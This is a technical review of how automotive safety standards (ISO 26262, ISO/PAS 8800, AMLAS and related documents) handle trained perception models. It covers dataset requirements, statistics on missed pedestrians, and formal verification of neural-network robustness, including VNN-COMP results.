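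### How much of Part 6 remains

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* counted 75 software techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to single units. It sorted these 34 by whether they work unchanged for trained models, need adapting or make sense only for code. About 40 per cent fell into the last group. The highly recommended techniques that work unchanged were concentrated at the lower ASILs, so the standard offers the least help with components whose failure would be most dangerous.

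The 2018 assessment scored the effects of a missing specification and an unreadable implementation separately. Salay and Czarnecki gave each method a weight of 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it, then calculated the usable methods' share of the total weight. For example, if three methods have weights of 2, 2 and 1 and one with a weight of 2 is unusable, the score is 0.6. A readable component without a specification had average scores across the four ASILs of 0.50 for verification (checking the design and implementation) and 0.52 for testing. The averages for an unreadable component with a specification were 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing.

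A neural pedestrian detector has both problems, so it can do no better than the lower score in each column. At most, about a quarter of the weighted verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. These scores measure how much of the standard a developer can follow, not how much safety is lost, because they count methods without measuring how many faults each one finds.

The rules for software architecture apply to trained models most easily, because they concern how components check one another. When a detector reports low confidence, a simple programmed rule could take over and treat any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. Two different detectors could also examine each scene and raise an alarm when they disagree. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* argues that such fault tolerance is essential at high ASILs.

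All of this assumes that the car has a separate unit for detecting pedestrians. A single network trained for the whole driving task has no such unit for the rules to apply to. Any division of labour that emerges inside the network can change completely if the training set changes slightly. The 2017 paper recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only in individual components, and Salay and Czarnecki's later assessment covers only that case.

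### Working within the existing process

Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues were more optimistic in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, a paper first posted in 2019 and revised after UL 4600 came out in April 2020. Most of them worked for exida, a functional safety consultancy, and they argued that a separate standard for machine learning would take years and could contradict the existing ones. Carmakers and suppliers already knew ISO 26262, and the trained component had to work alongside ordinary software developed under it. They therefore described what each of the standard's required documents, or "work products", should contain for a trained model. Drawing on ISO/PAS 21448, the SOTIF specification of the time, they also included the model's limitations in the hazard analysis.

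Their example is a system that keeps a car in its lane on a dry motorway, in daylight, at up to 120 km/h. The software requirements cover the images as well as the network. They require two people to mark the lane boundaries in each image and a third to check a random 10 per cent. The report on dependent failures records that someone produced the second set of markings by shifting the first by a constant amount, so the two sets agreed without being independent. A safety analysis also finds that two supposedly diverse networks had similar designs and the same training data, and so would tend to make the same mistakes. ISO 26262 already required analyses of shared causes of failure, and the example extends them to data.

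Radlak and colleagues also disagree with Salay and Czarnecki, who treat the trained model as a software unit under Part 6. Radlak and colleagues start instead in Part 3, where the developer defines the function and analyses its hazards, because decisions made there can rule out safer designs. For example, two diverse networks may need two graphics processors, and a software team cannot add the second once the hardware design is final. Radlak and colleagues also find a use for back-to-back testing, which Salay and Czarnecki had rejected. They use it to compare the network as trained with the version that runs in the car, which seems sensible because engineers often compress a network to fit the vehicle's computer.

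The proposal shows where the evidence should go but sets no pass marks for how strong it must be, and its authors describe the percentages in the example as arbitrary. They had not tried the process on a complete product and thought that doing so would need cooperation between industry and universities. They also report that researchers found 70 per cent of the highly recommended unit-level techniques usable, directly or after adaptation. That is more optimistic than the 2017 paper, which puts the unusable share at about 40 per cent however strongly the techniques are recommended.

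### What Swedish engineers thought

Practitioners had reached a similar conclusion. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on a project by the research institute RISE, Volvo's truck and car companies and two engineering firms. The team held monthly workshops with automotive experts in Sweden and reviewed the literature, starting from 14 papers and following citations in both directions. They then sent a ten-question survey to practitioners outside the project, who rated seven categories of challenges and five categories of proposed solutions.

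The workshops confirmed that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep neural networks. Borg and colleagues recommend learning from aerospace and putting more effort into the system around the network. One suggestion is a safety cage, a component that monitors the network and restricts what the car may do with its output. Another is to test the whole system in simulation, so that when the network misses a pedestrian, testers can judge the error by whether the car would have stopped in time.

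This is evidence of what a group of engineers believed in 2018. The team described its workshops as informal, and the survey went to people who were easy to reach, so the ratings cannot represent the industry as a whole.

### Which gaps later documents addressed

These studies describe the standards of 2011 to 2020, and ISO has since filled some of the gaps. The 2017 paper proposed that the definition of a hazard include harm from people's interactions with automation, such as when a driver trusts it too much. ISO 21448 now covers foreseeable misuse, which includes some of this harm. Salay and Czarnecki had noted that an early draft of ISO 21448 applied at the vehicle level and had no equivalent of ISO 26262's Part 6, which covers software.

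ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), partly fills the gap that ISO 26262 leaves for trained models. It covers the derivation of safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, and methods of verification. It concentrates on machine learning but does not go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. Developers can therefore use it to set requirements for data, but they still have to choose their own substitutes for code review and structural coverage.

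### Controllability without a driver

Even if every software rule fitted trained models, the controllability rating used to set the ASIL would still assume a driver. In a vehicle without one, the analyst could assign the worst rating, C3, to every hazard. That is cautious, but the rating would then no longer distinguish a failure that the vehicle can handle by pulling over from one that leaves it no time to react.

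In June 2026, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues proposed two substitutes in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand control to a backup system and reach a safe state before a fault leads to harm. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do. Each has four classes, from 0 (best) to 3 (worst).

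Engineers would measure transferability by deliberately causing faults and recording how often, how quickly and where the vehicle stops. The class has to reflect actual conditions as well as the design. A vehicle designed to pull onto the hard shoulder might qualify for T1, but only for T2 where parked cars block the shoulder and force it to stop in its lane. According to the paper, the developer must explain this one-class gap, close it with further evidence or avoid it by restricting where the vehicle operates.

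Predictability combines four measurements: whether the vehicle moves as people would expect in that situation, whether people can tell what it will do next, whether its signals match its movements, and whether it brakes or swerves for no visible reason. The worst of the four results determines the class. People also need time to respond. If a pedestrian must decide after three seconds whether to cross and needs one second to respond, the vehicle's next move must be clear within two seconds.

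The paper combines the classes as C = min(3, T + p), where the penalty p is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A T1 vehicle with P2 behaviour therefore gets C2. The authors, half of whom work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, call this formula illustrative. Taking the worse of the two classes would be simpler and sometimes stricter. For example, a vehicle rated T0 and P3 would get C3 instead of C2.

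Shinde and colleagues offer the result as supplementary evidence that leaves the ASIL procedure unchanged. They also say that it should inform the choice of controllability class, which could greatly affect the ASIL. For a potentially fatal hazard in an everyday situation, moving from C3 to C1 lowers the ASIL from D to B. The assumption that the backup system works would then justify less strict development. Shinde and colleagues try to prevent this by forbidding developers to count the same backup both as a reason for a lower rating and as a safety measure added afterwards, unless it is part of the system's original definition.

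Transferability also helps little when a trained detector misses an object, its most characteristic failure, because the vehicle can hand over control only after it detects a problem. If the detector misses a man at dusk and no other component detects the error, nothing activates the backup.

### The third edition

ISO is revising the whole standard. Work on the third edition was just starting in January 2024, and publication was likely in the last quarter of 2027, according to Ward (2024) in *Developments in ISO 26262*. Ward, head of functional safety at HORIBA MIRA, also complained of "tick box" attitudes among users of the standard, which often specifies what to do but not how.

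The parts of ISO 26262 are at different stages of revision. The project to revise Part 6 began on 21 October 2024, according to the German standards body DIN's project register entry, *Road vehicles*. DIN also lists a new title for Part 3, "Product development at the item level", in place of "Concept phase". Comments on the second working draft of Part 9, which covers safety analyses, closed on 3 March 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9*. Part 5, which covers hardware, is further along, and ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on it on 14 October 2026.

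The clearest statement about machine learning comes from the certification company UL Solutions, whose *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would adapt how Part 6 is applied to machine learning, extend an annex to cover its configuration and include guidelines for handling training data. These changes would address the gaps in specification and data that the Waterloo researchers identified. But UL Solutions published the forecast when drafting had barely begun, so it is better evidence of what the industry wanted than of what the final text will contain.

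The committee must also keep the new edition consistent with ISO/PAS 8800, and Ward listed this as an open question because AI standards were changing quickly. ISO must convert that specification into a full standard or withdraw it by the end of 2030, about three years after the third edition's expected publication. Rules that match it in 2027 may therefore need revision soon afterwards.

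## What ISO/PAS 8800 and related documents ask of trained models

ISO/PAS 8800 is the closest thing the car industry has to a supplement for trained models. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI elements. ISO published the 172-page document in December 2024. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds.

The document contains few hard rules. In the introduction, ISO explains that AI has so many uses, and changes so quickly, that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" on how to develop an AI system or what characteristics it must have. ISO therefore focuses on helping each developer build a safety argument for its own project. Every working clause ends with a list of work products, so the developer has to keep records at each stage. The document describes methods, mostly in general terms, but lets the developer set the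 pass marks.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning in automated driving. It also finds that existing standards, even combined, do not fully cover the limitations of deep neural networks, because these limitations are so varied.

### Which parts of a detector it covers

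A pedestrian detector usually contains ordinary software as well as a trained network. One program might resize each camera image before it reaches the network, and another might merge overlapping detections afterwards. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), ISO 26262 governs the ordinary programs, and ISO/PAS 8800 governs the network and the AI system as a whole.

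ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. The developer carries it out for the whole vehicle under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, then assigns the resulting safety requirements to the AI system. A component can need this process even if its hazards receive no ASIL. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the chipmaker Qualcomm. A driver-assistance system allows hands-off driving only on motorways. The car is on a similar road beside a motorway, but a trained component locates it on the motorway. The system offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car may leave its lane and hit something.

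The Qualcomm team rates this hazard S2, E2 and C2, for a total of 6, which is too low for an ASIL. ISO 21448 does not use exposure at this step, so any hazard with severity and controllability above zero needs a closer look at the remaining risk. The team concludes that engineers should stop treating a component without an ASIL as harmless, and should apply ISO/PAS 8800 to it if it uses AI and contributes to such a hazard.

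### Requirements for the trained model

In ISO's method, developers first derive requirements from what the function must do, the safety requirements it has inherited and the range of inputs it will receive. They then add requirements for properties such as robustness, and others based on safety analysis and weaknesses found in use. The Qualcomm team derives nine requirements from a single sentence, which says that the system shall use diverse sensing to make sure the vehicle is inside its operational design domain. For example, a GPS error of 5 metres must reduce accuracy by less than 1 per cent, and if the component's confidence falls below 0.80, it must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds.

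The team chose all these figures itself as a proof of concept, and one requirement shows how easily a threshold can go wrong. The component must classify its location correctly at least 99 per cent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If it classifies five times a second, the minimum rate the team sets for its confidence score, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99 per cent would allow 1,800 errors in that time, far more than the one permitted. Counting an unbroken run of errors as one event would reconcile the two limits, but that event could then last six minutes.

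Meeting the component's requirements must also keep the vehicle's overall risk acceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest comparing test results with a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and tightening the thresholds until the estimated risk meets it. At 100 km/h, one false classification every ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. The vehicle then meets the target only if at most one in 1,000 of these errors leads to an undesired event, and the developer needs evidence for that ratio too.

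*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind BMW's first "eyes-off" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The researchers argue that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken the vehicle's risk limit down into error rates for each component, and they consider this step the main gap. ISO 21448 suggests doing so at this level of automation but is vague about how. A developer who follows ISO/PAS 8800 therefore has a method for writing requirements and a record of where each came from, but still has to determine the error rates.

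Sometimes a trained model cannot meet its requirements, for example because the developer can't find enough suitable images. In the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle, as Skoglund and colleagues describe it, the problem then goes back to the designers of the surrounding system. The designers might restrict the car to daylight or add a second type of sensor, which reduces what the model has to achieve.

### Data requirements and the dataset lifecycle

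ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset much as ISO 26262 treats software. The developer writes requirements for the dataset, designs it, collects and labels the data, checks the result and maintains it. Verification checks the dataset against its written requirements, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) emphasises the links between dataset requirements and the higher-level requirements they support. For example, if a detector must work at night, a dataset requirement must specify night images, and a reader must be able to trace each requirement to the other.

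ISO lists properties that a safe dataset should have, including completeness, representativeness and independence. Independence means that information must not leak from the training data into the test data. A common mistake is to split the frames of one video at random between the two. Some test images are then almost identical to ones the model learned from, so its score is a poor measure of how well it detects new pedestrians. Leakage can also occur when the training and test data show the same places. A study found this overlap in nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public datasets used to test software that maps the road. Performance dropped significantly when the researchers tested on separate places, and some earlier conclusions about which designs worked best became doubtful.

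ISO also recommends a safety analysis of the dataset. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a design. Using "no" on a dataset, they might find that it has no pedestrians at night. Using "wrong", they might find that labellers marked a cyclist as a pedestrian.

ISO/PAS 8800 prescribes a method and records for data, but the developer decides how much data is enough. Abbaspour and colleagues try out their own minimums of 2,200 real-world frames for a test set and 10,000 images for the training and validation sets, all fully labelled. These minimums are easy to check, but a car recording ten frames a second collects 10,000 images in under 17 minutes, possibly on a single street. A dataset could pass while containing very few different pedestrians.

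### Architecture measures

ISO/PAS 8800 describes measures for designing the AI system, from which developers are expected to choose. ISO's August 2024 draft lists redundancy, training methods that make a model more robust, ways to recognise inputs unlike the training data, and confidence calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of its detections with a confidence of 0.80 are correct. Without calibration, a rule that triggers a safe state when confidence falls below 0.80 has no clear meaning. The list is in an informative annex, so developers do not have to use any particular measure.

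A simple monitor, such as the safety cage that Borg and colleagues suggested, is one of the most useful measures where it works. Skoglund and colleagues examined a system that uses AI to estimate the charge remaining in an electric car's battery. A wrong estimate could lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, to thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself uncontrollably. A conventional program therefore monitors the voltage and temperature and blocks the estimate when they indicate danger. Engineers can develop this program to a high integrity level because it is simple. But if it can't catch every dangerous failure, some of the safety requirements still apply to the AI component. This is a serious limitation for pedestrian detection, because no measurement as simple as temperature can show that the network has missed someone.

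### Testing and the analysis of output insufficiencies

Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer tests the AI component, then the AI system, and then validates the AI system within the larger system that contains it. ISO lists typical performance metrics in an annex but does not set required scores. Skoglund and colleagues recommend combining traditional tests with methods designed for AI. Testers can measure error rates with confidence intervals, add noise to the inputs, or concentrate on situations where errors are more likely. They can also use the model's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in the input, to search for images that it will probably get wrong.

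The choice of test conditions can matter as much as the number of tests. Werling and colleagues simulated how four factors (the intruding vehicle's offset, its orientation, the speed of the approaching car and rain) affect the distance at which a sensor detects a vehicle intruding into the car's path. Changing one factor at a time in 100 runs showed no significant effect of orientation. A second design, with 96 runs spread over all 16 combinations of high and low values, did show one, because in the simulation orientation mattered only at high speed. A rule that only required tests at different orientations and different speeds would allow the first design.

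ISO uses the term "output insufficiency" for an AI output, such as a missed pedestrian, that is not good enough for safety even though no fault caused it. When a test reveals one, the developer estimates the risk, looks for the root cause and decides what to change. Suppose a detector misses 200 pedestrians in a test and 150 of them wore dark clothes at dusk. The cause may be a shortage of such images in the training data, a requirement that never mentioned dusk, or a network that handles low contrast badly. Retraining on more dusk images would help in the first case but might do little in the third.

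ISO/PAS 8800 partly answers the objection that ISO 26262 has no sensible response to a trained model's known errors. The developer can keep a model that still makes mistakes, but must analyse and record the risk those mistakes pose. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves it to the developer to argue how many mistakes are acceptable.

### Confidence in AI development tools

Engineers build and train networks with large software frameworks that they did not write. An error in a framework can alter the trained weights without appearing in the engineers' own code. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore requires the developer to establish confidence in these frameworks and in the other tools that support the AI safety lifecycle. ISO 26262 already had a similar requirement for conventional tools.

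However, ISO gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, which now do much of the work on datasets. In their dataset paper, Abbaspour and colleagues describe large-scale pipelines in which a trained model labels the images and further automated checks look for mistakes. They cite a reduction of about a third in manual labelling effort. But a labelling model can miss the same things as the detector, just as human labellers can. A rule could require people to label a random sample independently and report how many pedestrians the tool had missed. ISO also gives no specific guidelines for AI tools that draft hazard analyses.

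### The assurance argument

All these records support an assurance argument, the part of the safety case that covers the AI system. ISO/PAS 8800 gives an example structure for this argument and discusses how to combine numerical targets with qualitative reasoning. The draft annex also describes "assurance claim points", places in the argument where the developer gives separate reasons for trusting an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. For a pedestrian detector, the developer could attach a claim point to the assumption that the test encounters are independent of one another, so that readers can find the reasons for it and challenge them.

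ISO/PAS 8800 prescribes a record and how to organise it. As with UL 4600, an assessor has firm grounds to object if an argument is missing, but weaker grounds if it is poor.

### Monitoring in use

Roads, clothing and vehicles change after a model is trained. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developer to keep monitoring the AI system in operation, periodically re-evaluate the assurance argument and respond to unacceptable risks. If the developer modifies the system, for example by retraining it, the new version must be approved again before release.

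A car cannot directly count the pedestrians it missed, because nobody has labelled what was there. The dataset paper lists substitutes. Software can compare the images a car now captures with the training data, or detect a fall in the model's confidence. Later, people can label a selection of recordings to measure the true error rate. Both software checks can fail in the most dangerous case, when a familiar-looking street contains a person and the detector is confident that it is empty. The developer also has to decide how large a change calls for retraining.

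### Limits and the plan for a successor

ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on machine learning in general and gives no details for particular methods such as deep networks. However, an annex helps developers identify software units within neural networks.

The document is already up for replacement, and ISO's catalogue has marked it "to be revised" since 10 February 2026. ISO first considered a new Publicly Available Specification in parts, but ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* shows that it abandoned the proposal for the general requirements on 16 March. By then it planned to develop full International Standards instead. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for them, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements.

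Part 2 will apply to any AI technology. ISO describes it as a foundation for later parts that can refine the requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning, and add examples of applications. This resembles aviation's supplements to DO-178C. More specific rules about evidence would fit best in a part on machine learning, but the two registered projects do not include one. On 2 June 2026, ISO began a separate technical report, TR 25016, on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases, so worked examples may reach developers before new requirements do.

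### Related documents

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method that Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage the team produces evidence and fills in a template for that part of the safety argument, so the argument develops along with the model. AMLAS is free guidance, not a standard. The SMIRK developers used it for their safety case.

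AMLAS requires the team to justify that its data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, the same qualities that HORIBA MIRA wants auditors to check. The team must also keep the verification data away from the people who train the model, who might otherwise adjust it until it passed. But AMLAS does not set the required performance either, so two teams could follow every stage and accept very different error rates.

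ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI and functional safety in every industry. It sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the report's framework to road vehicles but doesn't use its classes. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have been developing a successor, TS 22440, that would add them.

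ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the design, verification and validation of the whole automated driving system. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. A company building a driverless car would use both documents, while the maker of an AI battery monitor would need only ISO/PAS 8800.

In aviation, SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been drafting a joint process standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The draft concentrates on models that stop learning before they enter service, which makes assessment easier because the authority examines the same model that flies. Carmakers also usually freeze a model before release, but they may send out a retrained version every few weeks, and it is then unclear how much of the evidence for the old version still applies.

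### Why accuracy per frame is a poor pass mark

None of these documents sets a required error rate for a pedestrian detector. The share of camera frames in which the detector misses a pedestrian is the easiest rate to measure, so a committee adding a requirement might start with it. However, this rate provides little information when misses in successive frames are not independent, as the following example with invented numbers shows.

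Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 5 per cent of frames. The car has five frames to react, so braking fails only if the detector misses the person in all five. If the misses are independent, braking fails for 0.05⁵ of pedestrians, or about 3 in 10 million. Now suppose the detector misses the same 1 per cent of pedestrians in all five frames, and its other misses are spread among the rest. It can still miss 5 per cent of frames overall, but braking fails for at least 1 per cent of pedestrians, more than 30,000 times as many.

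| How the misses are distributed | Frames missed | Pedestrians missed in all five frames |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in every frame | 5% | About 3 in 10 million |
| Some pedestrians are harder to detect than others | 5% | About 1 in 42,500 |
| 1% of pedestrians are never detected, and other misses are scattered | 5% | About 1 in 100 |
| 5% of pedestrians are never detected, and all others always are | 5% | 1 in 20 |

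The second row shows that the simple calculation can fail even if the detector has some chance of seeing every pedestrian. Each pedestrian has a separate miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19. About half of the pedestrians have a miss rate below 3.6 per cent, and only about one in 70 has a rate above 20 per cent. Braking failures are still 75 times as common as under independence.

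A limit on missed frames could also favour the more dangerous product. A detector that misses 20 per cent of frames, each independently, fails to trigger braking for 0.2⁵ of pedestrians, or about 3 in 10,000, which is about 30 times better than the detector in the third row. Under a limit of 5 per cent missed frames, this detector would be rejected and the one in the third row accepted.

Careful safety cases can still assume that errors are independent. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a template that connects a perception component's performance to vehicle safety. Its case study assumes that occurrences of one kind of perception error are independent of each other, and the paper acknowledges that confidence in such claims needs more systematic treatment.

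Requiring the same accuracy under all conditions would help only partly. Connected Automated Driving's *2025 Gaps and Recommendations* gives the example of a network that recognises 90 per cent of cars and must keep that rate at any time of day. An equivalent rule for pedestrians would expose a detector that fails at dusk, but not one that misses people in wheelchairs equally often by day and night.

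A standard could instead require developers to count encounters. The developer would report the share of pedestrians the detector had not found by the last moment the car could still stop. The report would also give separate results for groups and conditions likely to be difficult for the detector, with the number of encounters behind each result.

Test encounters can show that the detector meets a moderate pass mark, but not a very strict one. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, a developer needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million. No test team can stage that many, so the remaining evidence has to come from the design of the whole system.

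Werling and colleagues show how redundancy can reduce testing. In their example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. They add one to each count of misses and two to the number of encounters, so that no sensor has an estimated miss rate of zero, which gives rates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them miss the same pedestrian in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops.

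This saving also depends on independence, now between sensors instead of frames. Werling and colleagues warn that radar and lidar can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from its background. If a shared weakness of this kind made two sensors miss the same 1 in 10,000 pedestrians, the system's failure rate would rise about tenfold, yet a test with 1,000 encounters would have a 90 per cent chance of including no such pedestrian. A standard that gave credit for redundancy would therefore have to require the developer to report each sensor's error rate, identify what could make the sensors fail together, stage those situations on a test track and report how often both failed.

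## Formal verification and what a standard could ask of it

Testing a detector against a very strict pass mark would take tens of millions of encounters with pedestrians. Formal verification seems to avoid this problem. It is a mathematical proof, usually done by computer, that a model or program has a stated property for every input in a stated set, so nobody has to try the inputs one at a time. The proof's value to a safety case depends on what the developer has proved.

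In a car with a trained detector, engineers can try to prove properties of the conventional code that runs the network, the network itself, or the driving rules around it. For example, they might prove that the code never reads outside its own memory, that slight noise in an image never changes the network's output, or that the driving rules keep the car a safe distance from any vehicle it has detected. A proof about one of these provides no evidence about the others, since code can handle memory correctly while running a network that never detects a person.

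### Local robustness

Many proofs about neural networks concern local robustness. Let x be an image, f(x) the class the network assigns it and ε a small distance. The network is locally robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ within distance ε of x. Researchers often measure the distance by the largest change in any single pixel value. If these values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and ε is 1, each value may change by at most one.

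A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can take three levels, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with 1,466 digits, so no test could try them all. A verification tool instead treats the images as one set, calculates a range that must contain every possible output, and checks whether the whole range is acceptable.

Suppose, for example, that a network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and calculates h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). The car brakes if the output, y = h₁ + h₂, is more than 0.3. On an empty road, noise can put x₁ and x₂ anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The developer wants to prove that the car will not brake for any of these inputs.

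The simplest tools use interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The difference x₁ − x₂ is greatest when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.4, so h₁ is at most 0.2. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 is greatest when both inputs are 0.6, so h₂ is also at most 0.2. Adding the two limits gives y ≤ 0.4, which is too high to prove that the car won't brake.

y actually never exceeds 0.2. If h₁ and h₂ are both positive, x₂ cancels out and y = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 0.2. If only one of them is positive, y equals that one, which is also at most 0.2. The interval bound is too loose because it combines the value of h₁ at x₂ = 0.4 with the value of h₂ at x₂ = 0.6, even though x₂ can't have both values at once.

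Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges reduces the problem, as long as the tool splits the right input.

| Inputs considered | h₁ at most | h₂ at most | y at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole range | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| x₂ from 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| x₂ from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| x₁ from 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| x₁ from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Splitting x₂ at 0.5 proves y ≤ 0.3, because the bound holds in both halves. Splitting x₁ instead leaves one half with a bound of 0.4, so it doubles the computation without improving the bound. Splitting x₂ into n equal strips proves y ≤ 0.2 + 0.2/n, so a bound of 0.21 takes 20 strips, and the bound never reaches the true maximum, however many strips are used.

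Splitting takes little computation with two inputs, but halving every input of the 32 by 32 image would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so tools for image networks need tighter bounds from the start. One way to get them is to keep the formulas and replace each max(0, z) with a straight line that lies on or above it. When z runs from −0.2 to 0.2, as it does here for h₁ and h₂, that line is z/2 + 0.1. Adding the two lines cancels the x₂ terms and gives y ≤ x₁ − 0.3. Since x₁ is at most 0.6, y ≤ 0.3, with no splitting needed.

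Tools can also split on neurons instead of inputs, treating "h₁ is zero" and "h₁ is positive" as separate cases. In the small example, four cases give the exact value, 0.2. But the number of cases can double with every neuron. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, describe the general problem as NP-complete, which means every known method can take exponentially long on the hardest instances. Their method cuts away parts of the input range that the tool has already shown to be safe. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that it more than halved the running time on one kind of stability problem.

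### What the tools can handle

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition that compares tools for verifying neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which 11 teams entered 13 tools. The round had 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool can prove the property, find a counterexample or reach no result.

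The networks vary enormously in size, as these examples show.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 |

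The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how much a proof about it covers. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only a single pixel change, so a developer could truthfully announce a proof about a network with 138 million parameters that covered very few changes to the input. In the vision transformer problems, every pixel value can change by one step out of 255, but the networks are more than a thousand times smaller. Their designers had to cut the number of layers and attention heads because networks of this type are so difficult to verify.

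A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, gets nothing for giving up and loses 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2026. In 2026, second place went to vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An older tool from the same university, nnenum, came eleventh, but it competed on fewer benchmarks.

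These rankings do not show how often a carmaker's proofs would succeed. The organisers scale the scores on each benchmark to give the best tool 100, so a tool could score 100 on the VGG-16 benchmark by solving two of its 18 problems if no other tool solved more. The share of problems solved also depends on how the designers chose them. For the vision transformers, they removed images for which a simple method gave a proof or an automated attack found a counterexample, which left a set harder than a random sample.

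Time is another limit. Tools have 100 seconds for each vision transformer problem. A car that records ten images a second collects 36,000 in an hour, and at that rate a tool could need 1,000 hours to check them.

### Choosing a property worth proving

Even a verification tool that solved every problem would need a property to check that matters for safety. ACAS Xu, which tells uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, is a favourable case. Its five inputs are quantities such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so an engineer can write a rule like "if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn". A note by Heidy Khlaaf and Philippa Ryan, in the TIGARS collection by Bloomfield and colleagues, points out that this worked because engineers had already built the system as a large lookup table and so knew what the network was supposed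 to do.

A camera supplies only pixel values, and nobody can write a formula over them that is true of every image with a pedestrian and false of every other image. Salay and Czarnecki found the same difficulty with written specifications, but it is more serious for formal verification, because verification tools accept only exact mathematical statements.

Local robustness avoids the problem by requiring only that the answer stays the same. A detector can therefore pass by making the same mistake every time, as in Salay and Czarnecki's snow test. The two vision transformers in the competition classify only about 60 and 62 per cent of unaltered images correctly, so even if a proof showed that their answers never changed, about four in ten could still be wrong.

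A developer can leave out the images that the detector gets wrong, but the proofs then cover only images very close to the ones it gets right. Small differences in pixel values also correspond poorly to what changes on a road. If a pedestrian takes half a step, the pixels along his outline may switch from dark to bright, far exceeding a limit of 1/255, although people would call the scene the same. Khlaaf and Ryan raise the opposite problem too, that one image can look almost unchanged to a person while another, equally far from the original, looks obviously altered. An attacker doesn't need invisible noise to fool a car, since covering a stop sign is easier.

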